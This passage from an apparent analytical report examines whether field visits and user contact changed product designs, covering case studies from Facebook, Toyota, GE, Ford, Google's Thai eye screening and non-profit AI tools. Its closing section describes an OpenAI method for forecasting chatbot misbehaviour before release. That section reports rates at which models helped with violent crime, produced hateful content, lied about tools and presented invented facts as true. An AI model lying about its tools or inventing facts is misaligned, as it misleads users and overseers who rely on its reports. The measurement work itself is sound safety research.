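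Students' concern for society may also last, but mainly affect what they do outside their jobs. *Creating a New Moral Imagination for Engineering*, in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that engineers who want to contribute to society in broader ways now do so mainly by volunteering or by doing more than their jobs require. An engineer might spend weekends helping a town with its water supply and weekdays designing a medical pump without ever visiting a hospital ward. In a survey of this engineer's values, the university course would appear to have succeeded, even though the pump's design would be no different.

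The case for incentives is therefore stronger than the case for a lasting effect of exposure, but it rests mostly on conditions inside companies, not on observations of the effect fading. At the large device makers that Privitera and colleagues studied, a graduate who had just spent a summer on hospital wards might know how to observe a nurse but still need the sales team's permission to do it.

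## Company field visits and what changed afterwards

Some companies pay for their engineers to visit the places where their products are used, and a few have published what happened afterwards. Unlike the participants in most experiments, these engineers had real products to change and customers to lose. But none of the accounts includes a control group, and many come from the company itself or from people repeating its account.

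### A month's data in 40 minutes

In 2013, a team of Facebook engineers and product managers travelled to Africa to see how the company's Android app performed there. They bought several phones and installed the latest version. According to Facebook's engineering blog, the app loaded slowly and crashed constantly because the connection was weak and intermittent and the phones had little memory. The team used up its monthly data plans in 40 minutes.

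The engineers were using the app under their users' conditions, which counts as direct exposure even though the post does not mention them watching or interviewing anyone. Afterwards, Facebook's offices in Seattle, London and Menlo Park worked on four problems:

| Problem | Main changes | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Slow loading on old phones | Start fewer features at launch and fetch news stories earlier | Start time down by more than 50% in the six months after the trip |
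| Expensive data | Compress images more efficiently and send them no larger than the screen can show | Data use down by 50% |
| Intermittent connections | Retry failed requests quickly and put the images a user will see next at the front of the queue | Reports of slow or failed images down by almost 90% in a year |
| Little storage space | Make separate versions of the app for different phones, without the code each phone doesn't need | App size down by 65% since the start of the year |

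The post shows unusually clearly how an observation led to a design decision. The app had been downloading photos at full resolution so that people could zoom in, which they rarely did on these phones. Engineers changed it to fetch a smaller copy first and a larger one only if somebody zoomed. They also adopted the WebP image format, which used 25 to 35% less data than JPG. WebP alone would not have halved the data used for photos, so the smaller copies and better reuse of stored images probably accounted for much of the remaining reduction.

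Halving data use is a big improvement, but a data plan that lasted the team 40 minutes would last only about 80 minutes. The post also gives no figure for crashes, although they were one of the team's main complaints.

Facebook might have made most of these changes without the trip. About two years before the post, it had begun to reorganise around mobile phones, training hundreds of employees and speeding up its releases. It also wanted to reach billions of new users. Engineers could have timed the app on an old phone at their desks. All four results compare the app with an earlier version, and the post doesn't include the app's rate of improvement before the trip. A comparison with Facebook's iPhone app, which the travellers don't seem to have tested, would have helped show whether the trip made a difference.

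The trip most plausibly contributed by showing engineers what their own numbers meant. They could see in a usage log how many megabytes the app consumed, but someone who never runs out of data might not realise that this was a month's allowance. Once the travellers knew, they could tell everyone else. The 40-minute figure fits in one line of a memo, so the trip's effect looks more like the facts route than the motivation route.

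Facebook also turned what it learned into routine tests. It began testing all major features on poor connections and used automated checks to alert engineers when new code made the app slower or used more data. Engineers who had never travelled to Africa would then find out about problems that had once taken a trip there to notice. A pump company could do the same by adding a kinked tube to its standard tests.

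### An hour of slow internet

Facebook later tried to bring some of these conditions to the office. The World Economic Forum's *Why has Facebook introduced ‘2G Tuesday’?* (2015), an article from Quartz Africa, describes how the company slowed its site for staff for an hour on Tuesdays to imitate 2G, an old and slow kind of mobile connection. Facebook had more than 120 million active users in Africa, 57% of whom used basic phones with 2G.

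2G Tuesdays cost far less than a trip and could reach employees who would never go on one. But an hour on a slow connection reproduces only one of the difficulties the travellers met. The employee's phone still has plenty of memory and storage, and nobody runs out of data. Like the students who put up a tent in oven mitts, employees may notice the difficulty they are simulating and overlook the others.

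It is hard to trace any particular change to 2G Tuesdays. Facebook Lite, a version of the app for slow connections and cheap phones, was already out when the article appeared. Lite is smaller than one megabyte, whereas a typical 20-megabyte app can take more than half an hour to download over 2G. Lite reached 100 million monthly users in under nine months. In its account of building Lite, Facebook credits research in emerging markets, data showing that it needed to support an old version of Android, and tools that simulated 2G networks for testing. Mediated exposure and simulation therefore contributed a lot to what was probably Facebook's most thorough redesign for these users.

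Facebook also had a commercial reason to make these improvements. According to the Quartz Africa article, it hoped to grow in regions such as Africa and South America, where it earned about a tenth as much per user as in the United States and Canada.

### A minivan and 53,000 miles

Toyota's chief engineer Yuji Yokoya is famous for driving across North America to redesign the Sienna minivan, whose second generation went on sale in 2003. Later versions of the story link specific places to improvements. According to the blog Just A Car Guy (2017), Yokoya learned on a bridge over the Mississippi that the van needed to be steadier in crosswinds, on gravel roads in Alaska that the steering drifted, and on the crowded streets of Santa Fe that the van should turn more tightly.

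Several reports from the launch describe the trip, but their details differ. Soltani's *2004 Toyota Sienna Preview* gives the distance as 50,000 miles instead of the usual 53,000. Autoblog's *2005 Toyota Sienna Review* says Yokoya drove through "every state", which would have to include Hawaii. It also says he drove the old Sienna before designing the new one, while the trade publication WardsAuto reported at the launch that he drove both the old model and prototypes of the new one. If WardsAuto is right, part of the trip tested a design that already existed. Lean Blog's *Global domination, the Toyota way* (2005) quotes a newspaper as saying he drove "various types of minivans".

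WardsAuto credits the trip with many of the improvements and says it took the place of focus groups. But the same article reports that buyers who had rejected the old Sienna mainly found it too small and awkward to get in and out of, which Toyota could have learned without the trip. Meachen and Biederman's *Toyota brings new 2004 Sienna minivan to market* adds that the company was trying to beat the Honda Odyssey and borrowed freely from its rivals. The rear seat that folded into the floor came from Honda, the powered tailgate from Chrysler, and the opening windows in the sliding doors from Mazda, all of which an engineer could have found in showrooms.

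The handling changes are the most likely to have come from the trip, because few buyers would think to tell a focus group about steering drift on gravel. The new van was four inches wider than the old one, yet its turning radius was more than three feet shorter. But this part of the story seems to come from Toyota, which was trying to revive a model whose sales had fallen from 103,137 in 2000 to 80,915 in 2002.

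The 53,000-mile drive did not fix every safety problem in the van either. Consumer Reports' *Toyota Sienna* calls the 2004 model a class leader in comfort, refinement and safety, but criticises its relatively long stopping distance.

### The scanner that became a pirate ship

The story of General Electric's scanner for children is better evidence that a visit led to a new design. Milwaukee Magazine's *A Scanner Not So Darkly* (2013) describes how Doug Dietz, an industrial designer at GE Healthcare, went to a hospital to watch his new MRI scanner in use. He had been designing GE products for about twenty years and was pleased with the scanner until he saw a young girl become so frightened that she could not have her scan.

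He then brought in experts from a children's museum, hospital staff who help children cope with treatment, and children themselves. Together they created the Adventure Series, which leaves the scanner's technology unchanged but turns the machine and its room into a scene such as a pirate ship or a campsite. When a boy complained about the noise, the team designed a spaceship room and presented the noise as the sound of its thrusters. A designer who was satisfied with the scanner probably would not have thought of this without seeing a frightened child, or at least hearing about one.

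The story is much weaker on whether the rooms reduced harm. Sedating a child carries some risk, so the usual measure of success is how many children need it, but the starting figure changes from one telling to the next:

| Source | Share of children sedated | Which children |
|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee Magazine, citing Dietz | About 80% | Aged 3 to 8, having scans |
| Upworthy | Over 80% | Having MRI or CT scans at one Pittsburgh hospital |
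| Good News Network | 80 to 95% | Under nine, having MRI or CT scans |
| Becker's Hospital Review | About 28% | Having MRI scans, with no age limit given |

The lowest figure may be consistent with the others, because older children find it easier to lie still. For the same reason, a hospital could appear to have cut sedation dramatically just by comparing all its patients with Dietz's figure for the youngest.

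There are even fewer figures for what happened afterwards. Milwaukee Magazine gives only one result, that hospitals with the rooms reported doing 7% more scans. GE HealthCare says in the small print for its *Adventure Series*, dated November 2023, that its evidence is anecdotal and that it has no substantive clinical data. Three customers had reported less sedation, but the company warns that many other factors can affect sedation rates. It also offers hospitals advertisements and leaflets to promote the rooms, which could explain some of the extra scans.

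Preparation, distraction and guided imagery can also help children have MRI scans without sedation. The hospital in the Becker's article used these methods to carry out almost 2,000 such scans over eight years. A hospital that bought a themed room and trained its staff at the same time would not know which had helped. Dietz's visit may well have spared many children sedation, but GE HealthCare has not published the before-and-after counts that would support that claim.

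### The recall coordinator and the burned Pinto

Seeing the consequences of a dangerous product had much less effect at Ford. Dennis Gioia, who had degrees in engineering and business, became the company's recall coordinator in 1973. He oversaw about 100 recalls and looked for new problems that might require one. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics*, first published in 1992, Gioia (2013) tries to explain why he did not do more about the Pinto.

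The Pinto was a small car with its fuel tank behind the rear axle. In a collision from behind, metal studs on the axle housing could puncture the tank, and a spark could ignite the petrol. Ford had crash-tested 11 cars before the launch, and the tank survived only in three that it had modified. One possible fix would have cost $11 per car. Gioia did not know about these tests and had only a few reports of Pintos catching fire after slow collisions. One report included photographs of a car in which several people had died. The photographs disturbed him, but he filed the report without marking it as special.

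Gioia later saw a burned Pinto at a depot that some employees called the "Chamber of Horrors". He felt immediate revulsion and soon asked his department to consider a recall, even though his file was almost empty. His colleagues, who had not shared the experience, wondered why he had raised the case. Everyone, including Gioia, voted against recommending a recall.

Gioia learned very little from the burned car that he hadn't learned from the photographs, so this is one of the clearest examples of exposure motivating someone without giving them new facts. It also shows how quickly that motivation can run out. Seeing the car led Gioia to put the Pinto on the agenda, but he had no evidence to offer at the meeting.

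Gioia explains his vote with the idea of a script, a mental template people use to interpret familiar situations and decide what to do. His script was to support a recall when there were many reports or a cause he could trace, and the Pinto had neither. He had so many cases that he sometimes confused them, and he could not think each one through. Early in the job he had woken at night worrying that he had missed something, but he soon learned to suppress such feelings. He does not remember having a strong sense at the time that the decision was an ethical one.

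Gioia's own choices support this account. He owned a Pinto throughout and sold it to his sister, which he would hardly have done if he had thought it unusually dangerous. Driving it every day had not made him aware of a danger that appeared only in certain crashes.

A less forgiving explanation is that Gioia noticed the dilemma and held back. In an interview for Corporate Crime Reporter's *Penn State’s Denny Gioia and The Homicide Prosecution Of Ford Motor Company*, he said that he had a reputation as "the bleeding heart liberal in the room" and needed to protect his credibility. He may have held back at some times and, at others, followed a script without noticing a dilemma. He recommends training that interrupts employees' routines and prompts them to think. That could help employees who are following a script, but it would do little for someone who has already thought about the problem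 and expects to lose the argument.

Gioia's first vote was also more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Like a doctor who has just seen a patient bleed on warfarin, he had one terrible case, which was little evidence of how often such cases occurred. He told Corporate Crime Reporter that he usually wanted 25 to 50 reports and had no more than five. But the count may have been misleading. He suspects that he received few reports because people did not at first assume that a part had failed. When a count is that unreliable, investigating the cause makes more sense than relying on the count.

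In 1974 Gioia got the missing evidence about the cause from a memo on the original crash tests that somebody left on his desk, and his department looked at the Pinto again. His two accounts disagree about what happened next. In the essay, he says that he and his colleagues again voted against a recall because rival small cars were not much better. In the interview, he says that they recommended a recall and executives turned it down for the same reason. The essay is probably more reliable because it is closer in time to the events and less flattering to Gioia, though he wrote it almost twenty years later. Ford recalled the Pinto only in 1978, after heavy press criticism and a federal finding that the car was defective.

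### Myanmar after years of warnings

In 2018, Facebook had about 20 million users in Myanmar but no staff or office there, according to the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) it commissioned from the non-profit BSR. BSR found that for most people online in Myanmar, Facebook was the internet. Some people used the platform to spread hatred of Muslims, especially the Rohingya, a persecuted minority.

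People who knew Myanmar had been warning Facebook about this for years. Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* traces the warnings back to 2013. In 2014 the researcher Matt Schissler gave Facebook officials specific examples in a series of calls and messages, including a page whose name threatened genocide against Muslims. That page came down, but Reuters also quotes a woman whose contact at Facebook never connected her to anyone who could deal with the wider problem. In 2015 the entrepreneur David Madden gave a talk at the company's headquarters, with about a dozen Facebook people in the room. He told Reuters he left thinking they would act. Devex reports that the American ambassador at the time could not get a meeting with the company.

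In June 2018 Facebook made what the news agency AFP called its highest-profile visit yet to Myanmar. By then about 700,000 Rohingya had fled an army crackdown that began the previous August. Global Voices reports that the head of a United Nations investigation had said in March that hate speech was rampant and largely unchecked on Facebook.

Coconuts' *Facebook’s face-saving Myanmar tour becomes fake news fodder* (2018) reports that Simon Milner, Facebook's vice president for public policy in the region, met officials at the Ministry of Information. Two days later, the company began removing hardline nationalists. It banned the Buddhist movement Ma Ba Tha and two prominent monks, according to *Facebook blacklists Myanmar hardline Buddhist group* (2018), an AFP story carried by BSS. Milner admitted that Facebook had been slow. A false story that he had made a deal with the government to silence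 its opponents then spread on Facebook, where users shared it more than 5,000 times.

Facebook made several larger changes that year:

- **Reviewers.** It had two Burmese-speaking reviewers in early 2015, according to NDTV, and 99 by November 2018.
- **Rules.** It began removing misinformation that could contribute to imminent violence.
- **Fonts.** More than 90% of phones in Myanmar used a text system called Zawgyi, which could not properly display Facebook's help pages. Facebook stopped offering Zawgyi to new users and improved its font converters.
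- **Detection.** In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook itself found 13% of the hate speech it removed, and users reported the rest. Its own share rose to 52% by the second quarter of 2018 and 63% by the third.

These details come mainly from two company posts, *Update on Myanmar* (Su, 2018) and *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018). The posts describe real design decisions, but the June visit probably caused few of them. Facebook had set up a team for Myanmar earlier in the year and had banned another extremist monk in January. Detection reached 52% in the second quarter, which was mostly over before Milner arrived.

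Bad publicity fits the timing better. Facebook's August statement that it had been "too slow" came a day after the Reuters investigation. According to Fortune (2018), Facebook banned 13 pages with 1.35 million followers in October, immediately after a critical New York Times report. Michael Lwin, a technologist in Yangon whom BSR consulted, told Devex that the company's usual response when things went wrong was "damage control".

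The detection figures also don't measure how much hate speech remained. If people posted 1,000 hateful messages and Facebook removed 100, including 63 it had found itself, its figure would be 63% even though 900 were still online. Kissane, in *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, accuses the company of deceptive public relations when it answers questions about moderation. Despite the bans, the army opened two new Facebook accounts in 2020, according to Radio Free Asia's *Critics Warn of Deception as Myanmar Military Returns to Facebook*.

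An earlier visit might not have changed much, because Facebook already had the most important facts. The font problem may be an exception, since an engineer who borrowed a phone in Yangon could have discovered within minutes that its owner couldn't read the instructions for reporting a threat.

### What the visitors could change

The visitors' authority and the kind of problem they found may help explain why some visits led to changes and others didn't.

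| Case | Who went | What they could decide | What they learned about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook in Africa | Engineers and product managers | How the app worked | Technical constraints |
| Toyota Sienna | The chief engineer | Much of the van's design | Technical constraints and buyers' comfort |
| Children's scanner | An industrial designer | The look of the machine and room | Patients' fear |
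| Ford Pinto | The recall coordinator | Whether to propose a recall | A risk to people in the car |
| Facebook in Myanmar | A public policy executive | Probably rules and bans, but not the software | A risk to the Rohingya, whether or not they used Facebook |

Facebook's engineers in Africa could improve the app themselves, and their company stood to gain users. Gioia could only propose a recall, which would have cost Ford money and damaged one of its few cars suited to the oil crisis of the time. These cases therefore can't show whether authority or commercial interest mattered more. The flight-route study also suggests that the company's interests matter, since easier visits reduced the cost of penalties far more than the number of violations. Dietz got his company to respond to a child's fear, but with something it could sell, and he left the expensive machinery unchanged.

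Visitors are also much more likely to encounter some problems than others. An app that is slow on a bad connection will be slow for every engineer who tries it there, but engineers will almost never see a Pinto fire or a Therac-25 overdose. A visitor to Myanmar who only tested the app would not have seen the harm, because it happened to people elsewhere. Pump engineers on a ward will probably see a kinked tube on their first morning but could visit for years without seeing a nurse enter the wrong drug concentration.

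### Why successful visits get published

*Enterprise Apps In The Field* (2016), an article from UIE, a company that runs design conferences, tells a typical story about field visits. A software team watches its users at work for the first time, and the developers who went on the visits start to have better ideas than those who stayed behind. Months later, the team shows the product to its harshest critics, who have no complaints. The article does not name the team's company or give any figures, and it ends by advertising a workshop. It also says the team had started showing its designs to some of these critics during development, which alone might explain their approval.

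Companies have more reason to publicise a successful field visit than an unsuccessful one, so published accounts can mislead even when they are all accurate. Suppose 100 companies send engineers to watch users, and 10 of the visits lead to a clear improvement. If five of those 10 companies publish an account, and only one of the other 90 does, five of the six published cases will be successes. Readers would conclude that visits usually work, although 90 of the 100 led to no clear improvement.

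Failures usually become public in other ways. The public knows about Myanmar because activists, reporters and UN investigators kept raising it, and about the burned Pinto because Gioia left Ford and became a professor. These cases are unrepresentative too, since they attracted attention only because people died. A visit where people found nothing and nobody was harmed is probably the most common kind of failure and the least likely to be published.

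Companies could make their accounts more convincing by recording, before a trip, which changes they already plan to make and how fast the product is improving. If Facebook had done this in 2013, it could have shown which of its four improvements were already planned or under way when the team arrived in Africa.

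## AI developers in clinics, public services and communities

Much of an AI system's behaviour comes from its training data. If developers train it on clear photographs or quiet recordings, it may pass every test in the office and then fail in a dim clinic or a noisy classroom. Developers could discover this by visiting such places or by having someone send back realistic data. Researchers have followed a few AI projects closely enough to show how developers learned about such problems and what they changed.

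### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy damages the back of the eye and can blind people with diabetes if it isn't caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) found that nurses usually emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks, then waited another week or two for results.

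Google had trained a model that could grade a photograph for diabetic retinopathy in less than ten minutes. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) describes a test on 25,326 stored photographs from Thailand's screening programme. On stored images, the model identified signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy. The photographs came from the country where the model would be used, but the test included only those clear enough to grade. It left out the unclear ones, which later caused the most trouble.

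Google's researchers then regularly visited 11 clinics over eight months, as Beede (2020) describes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. They watched nurses screen patients and interviewed them about the old way of working and, once it arrived, the new system. Beede was a user experience researcher, whose job is to study how people use a product and advise the people who build it. She doesn't mention whether the engineers who trained the model came too.

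In the clinics, the model rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject anything below a quality threshold, to avoid unreliable grades from blurred pictures. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Under the study's original rules, a patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, and could lose a day's work. Nurses were frustrated when the model rejected photographs in which they could see no sign of disease, and some wasted time retaking or editing them.

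The internet connection was another problem, because the system had to upload each photograph before grading it. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours. Some clinics had to reschedule appointments, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*.

During the visits, Beede and colleagues also learned of a use for the system that an accuracy test could not have shown. Several nurses said doctors dismissed their readings of the photographs ("They don't believe us," one said), and they hoped to use the model's results as proof.

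In response to what they saw, the researchers changed the rule for refused photographs so that eye specialists would review each one alongside the patient's medical records before deciding whether the patient needed to travel. This counts as a design decision because it altered a safeguard around the product, but the documented change was to the study's procedures, not the model. MIT Technology Review mentions adjusting the model to handle imperfect photographs only as something Google could do.

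Leaving the threshold alone may have been wise. A lower threshold would have spared patients some trips, but the model would have graded photographs in which a blur might hide the disease. The new rule kept the threshold and sent the doubtful cases to a person, which meant more work for Thailand's few specialists. Google could have learned from a usage log how many photographs the model refused, but not about the dim rooms or the lost wages.

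### Accuracy in 7,651 patients

Google and its Thai partners also measured the model's accuracy in working clinics. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analysed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The model gave its result on the spot, and regional retina specialists checked every photograph as a precaution. The researchers then compared both with the verdicts of a separate group of specialists. These are the results for retinopathy severe enough to threaten a patient's sight:

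| Measure | Model | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts overall | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Patients with the disease whom they identified | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Patients without it whom they cleared | 95.4% | 95.5% |

Only the difference in the middle row is statistically significant. Of every 100 patients with sight-threatening disease, the model would miss about 9 and the regional specialists about 15.

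The study's accuracy figures are good evidence that the model performs well, but no evidence that its developers' visits to clinics improved it. The study ran from December 2018 to March 2020, alongside the visits rather than after them, and was published later. It compared the model with specialists, not with an earlier version or one whose developers had not visited clinics. The model had also done well on stored photographs before the fieldwork, and nobody has documented that Google retrained it because of what the researchers saw.

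The visits are more likely to have reduced unnecessary travel. Clinics referred 2,412 of the patients, or 31.5%, but that total includes referrals for suspected disease, poor eyesight and ungradable photographs, so it doesn't show how many trips the new rule prevented.

Accurate screening prevents blindness only if patients then get treated. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend a specialist appointment afterwards. Attendance is closer to a measure of harm than accuracy is, but the study compares ways of screening, not ways of developing the software.

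Google has since handed much of the work of expanding its system to other companies. In October 2024, it announced that it was licensing the model to Forus Health and AuroLab in India and Perceptra in Thailand. The three companies would seek local regulatory approval and aim for 6 million free screenings over ten years. Wang (2025), Google's country director for Thailand, put Perceptra's share of those screenings at about 1 million. The model had already supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide, according to Google's *Supporting a healthier and greener India with our AI*.

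By 2026, Google's model was one of several in a growing field. Singapore was using a different system, SELENA+, nationwide, and an evaluation of 20,258 screening episodes in England found that software could cost-effectively replace the first human grader, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. In November 2026, Thailand's health ministry signed an agreement with the drug company Bayer that aims to expand AI eye screening from 2 million people to 4 million, the Thai news site Sanook (2026) reports. That target is for AI screening in general, so it is evidence of demand for such tools, not of how widely Google's is used. The number of screenings also doesn't show how many photographs a model still rejects, which would be a better sign of whether the lessons from the clinics lasted.

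### Eight tools for farmers, patients and schools

The Thai project had an unusually large company behind it. By contrast, Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, studied eight free tools run by non-profit institutions in seven countries, including India, Kenya and Colombia. In June and July 2025 they interviewed ten AI developers and seven experts in fields such as farming or health. The experts worked with both the developers and the field staff, and part of their job was to tell the developers what users needed.

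The project most like the Thai one was ReadAI, a pseudonym for a tool that listens to children read aloud and records their mistakes. The team first recorded children with noise-cancelling microphones. The resulting model did badly in the noisy places where children actually took the reading test, so the team had to record them again under realistic conditions. This is a clear, documented technical change, and an expensive one to make late. The developers of FarmerChat, which answers farmers' questions, recorded voices in the fields where farmers would use it.

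If ReadAI's developers had spent an afternoon at a school, they might not have needed the first round of recordings. But they didn't necessarily need to go themselves, since a field worker with an ordinary phone could have sent them a noisy recording. Once they had realistic recordings, they could use them to measure the problem and train a new model.

Developers of PROMPTS, a text-message service for mothers in Africa, made a change more directly related to safety, based on mediated exposure. People on the project labelled about 100,000 messages that users had sent to a human helpdesk. The developers used these messages to train a program that estimates how likely a message is to describe an emergency and sends urgent messages to a person. Existing programs had failed because the women often mixed English with local languages.

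Useful feedback did not always lead to a lasting change. VetBot gives advice on livestock, and volunteers who taught farmers to use it passed their complaints directly to the developers. One complaint was that VetBot didn't recognise Tamil dialect words, such as local terms for "fever". The developers added the words to the model's instructions, but the list kept growing until they gave up and asked farmers to use standard Tamil. They understood the problem but had no affordable way to fix it.

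ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in India. When it lacked an answer, it forwarded the question to local experts and combined their replies. The experts were busy and often replied too late, after the health worker had asked someone else or left the patient without guidance. A developer who saw only the eventual answer might think the system had worked.

Dennison and colleagues document these go-betweens far more thoroughly than any meetings between developers and users. Some developers may have spent weeks in villages, but the interviews do not show how often this happened or compare them with developers who didn't go. The researchers did not interview farmers or patients. Two of the four researchers had helped build three of the tools, though they took no part in the interviews. Every project had lasted long enough to have active users, so the sample leaves out tools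 that failed because nobody passed the complaints on.

Even with experts and field staff involved, teams worked on accuracy and obviously dangerous answers but gave no attention to subtler harms, such as caste bias, because time and money were short. A single farmer can easily tell a volunteer that the app doesn't understand "fever", but would find it much harder to notice that the app gives worse advice to people of another caste.

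### A wildfire app that did not exist yet

ReadAI's developers learned about the noise after they had built a model. Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues tried to avoid that problem by consulting people first. In *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (October 2026), they asked 30 residents of Los Angeles County about a proposed phone app that would estimate a home's wildfire risk from photographs. The app existed only as sketches, one of which showed a sample score of 72 out of 100.

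Seven of the 30 residents joined a 90-minute online town hall, and the other 23 watched a recording of the presentation and filled in a survey. The research team, which included engineers and a computer scientist, therefore had direct contact with only seven residents, over Zoom. No participant lived in Altadena or Pacific Palisades, two of the places hit hardest by the January 2025 fires, and 83% had never had to evacuate or suffered property damage from a wildfire.

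Of the 28 people who answered a question about their concerns, 18 chose privacy or data security. One worried about the app "selling my info to insurance companies". At the town hall, residents named dangers that a photograph of one house could miss, such as wind, eucalyptus trees and neglected land next door. Cost was the most common obstacle to acting on the app's advice, chosen by 19 of 29 people.

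Hosseini and colleagues turned these answers into provisional requirements under nine headings. For example, the app should stay disconnected from insurers unless a resident chooses to share a report, and it should show what each recommended repair would cost. It should also check that a photograph is clear enough before the resident submits it, which might spare residents some of the frustration that Thai nurses felt.

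These are stated requirements, the second level of the outcome ladder. No technical choice had changed yet, because there was no model to change. The researchers didn't write down their own requirements before hearing from residents, so it is hard to tell what the residents added. A competent designer would probably have included a privacy policy anyway, but might not have thought of the eucalyptus trees.

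The study does leave a record of the requirements, so if the finished app sends scores to insurers by default, anyone can see which requirement its builders dropped. But residents could not stop the builders from dropping it. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Producing AI*, propose giving communities a veto at several stages of development. The idea came from workshops with 20 people, and they have not yet tested it.

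### What makers of human-like AI overlooked

Consulting people early works only if developers realise whom to consult. In *I Hadn't Thought About That*, Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 American researchers, designers and engineers who worked on chatbots, robots and other AI that imitates human communication. They asked each person about a recent project and about neurodivergent people, including autistic people, who often communicate in ways others don't expect.

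Nearly all 16 had overlooked what their systems might teach users and other developers about how a normal person communicates. Some assumed that certain behaviors distinguish humans from bots, without considering that many autistic people don't behave that way. This matters partly because people have long insulted autistic people by comparing them to robots. Human-like design also has a practical drawback, since earlier research that Rizvi and colleagues cite found that autistic people tend to prefer less human-like chatbots and robots, while a more human-like design can please other users.

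The omission is striking because the researchers recruited partly through groups that support disabled people and other minorities in technology, where awareness should be higher than usual. But it is only indirect evidence about the effect of contact, because the study didn't compare developers who had worked with autistic users against developers who hadn't, and 16 participants are too few for that comparison. Knowing an autistic colleague also wouldn't necessarily make someone think about what a chatbot implies.

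The phrase in the paper's title suggests an easier remedy. An interviewer's question was apparently enough to make someone notice the gap, and a colleague could ask the same question in a design meeting. Even after noticing that a chatbot might exclude autistic people, the developers would still need to ask them how they would like it to talk.

### Whether findings reach the builders

In most of these projects, someone other than the model's developers dealt with its users, for good reasons. A user researcher knows how to interview nurses without leading them. A volunteer who lives among farmers speaks their language and will return the next week, while an engineer would need an interpreter and might stay two days.

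The drawback is that a go-between decides what is worth passing on. Like the factory staff who overlooked the loose screws in Tyre and von Hippel's study, a field worker might ignore a detail that would tell a developer exactly why a model was failing. A finding can also reach the developers and go no further, as happened with the laser scanner that Martin and Barnett studied. The AI projects did better than that:

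| Project | Who dealt with users | What they learned | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's eye screening | User researchers | Refused photographs caused unnecessary trips | The rule for refused photographs, with no documented change to the model |
| ReadAI | Staff who ran the reading tests | Children read in noisy places | The training recordings |
| VetBot | Volunteers | Farmers used dialect words | The model's instructions, until the list grew too long |
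| ASHABot | Field staff, and experts who read logs | A new benefit for families with baby girls was missing | The documents the system draws on |
| Wildfire app | The research team, mostly by survey | Residents distrusted insurers | A provisional requirement |

Findings can therefore reach developers who aren't there. The experts on ASHABot received each day's conversations by email and could ask for fixes at any time, unlike a researcher who delivers one report at the end of a project. But this was also one of the easiest problems to solve, because they could add the missing benefit to the system's documents without retraining anything. ReadAI is a better test, because the team had to repeat substantial work. It had little choice, since a reading assessment that doesn't work in a noisy room is almost useless.

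The form of the evidence probably also helped. Developers can train a model on noisy recordings or dim photographs and measure whether it improves. Beede and colleagues list the chance to use real clinical data in evaluations as one benefit of working in clinics. A patient's lost wages are harder to turn into training data. Google's researchers dealt with lost wages by changing a rule, which they could do because they were helping to run the study.

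They may have fewer chances to do so now that other companies hold licences. A Thai nurse's complaint about a photograph the system rejected may have to go through Perceptra before it reaches anyone who can retrain the model.

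## How frontier labs learn about deployment

Unlike ReadAI's developers, who could find out where children took their reading tests, an alignment team at a frontier lab cannot list the places where people use its model. The same chatbot may help one person file a tax return and another cope with the death of a parent. These teams learn about deployment mostly from recorded conversations. Labs also run interviews, consult experts and the public, send engineers to customers, and use the models themselves.

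### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Labs usually test an unreleased model on prompts that staff have written, or have picked because earlier models handled them badly. Such tests can provoke rare and severe failures, but they are a poor guide to how often a failure will occur in ordinary use. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for estimating this, called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

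1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have another model grade the responses for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare.

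If the graders find 20 hateful responses among 100,000 that the new model wrote, OpenAI predicts 20 per 100,000 after release and can later check the prediction. Three of the researchers had published an earlier version of this work on OpenAI's alignment research blog, so alignment researchers built this way of learning about deployment instead of waiting for another team's report.

Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four versions of GPT-5, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They first tested whether it could predict if a kind of harmful content would become more or less common. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of the 13 (54%). Three of its six misses concerned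 extremist content, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not predict any change. That is a real weakness of the test, but the simulation's lead is smaller when this category is excluded, with 9 of 10 correct against 7 of 10.

Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

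| Misbehaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
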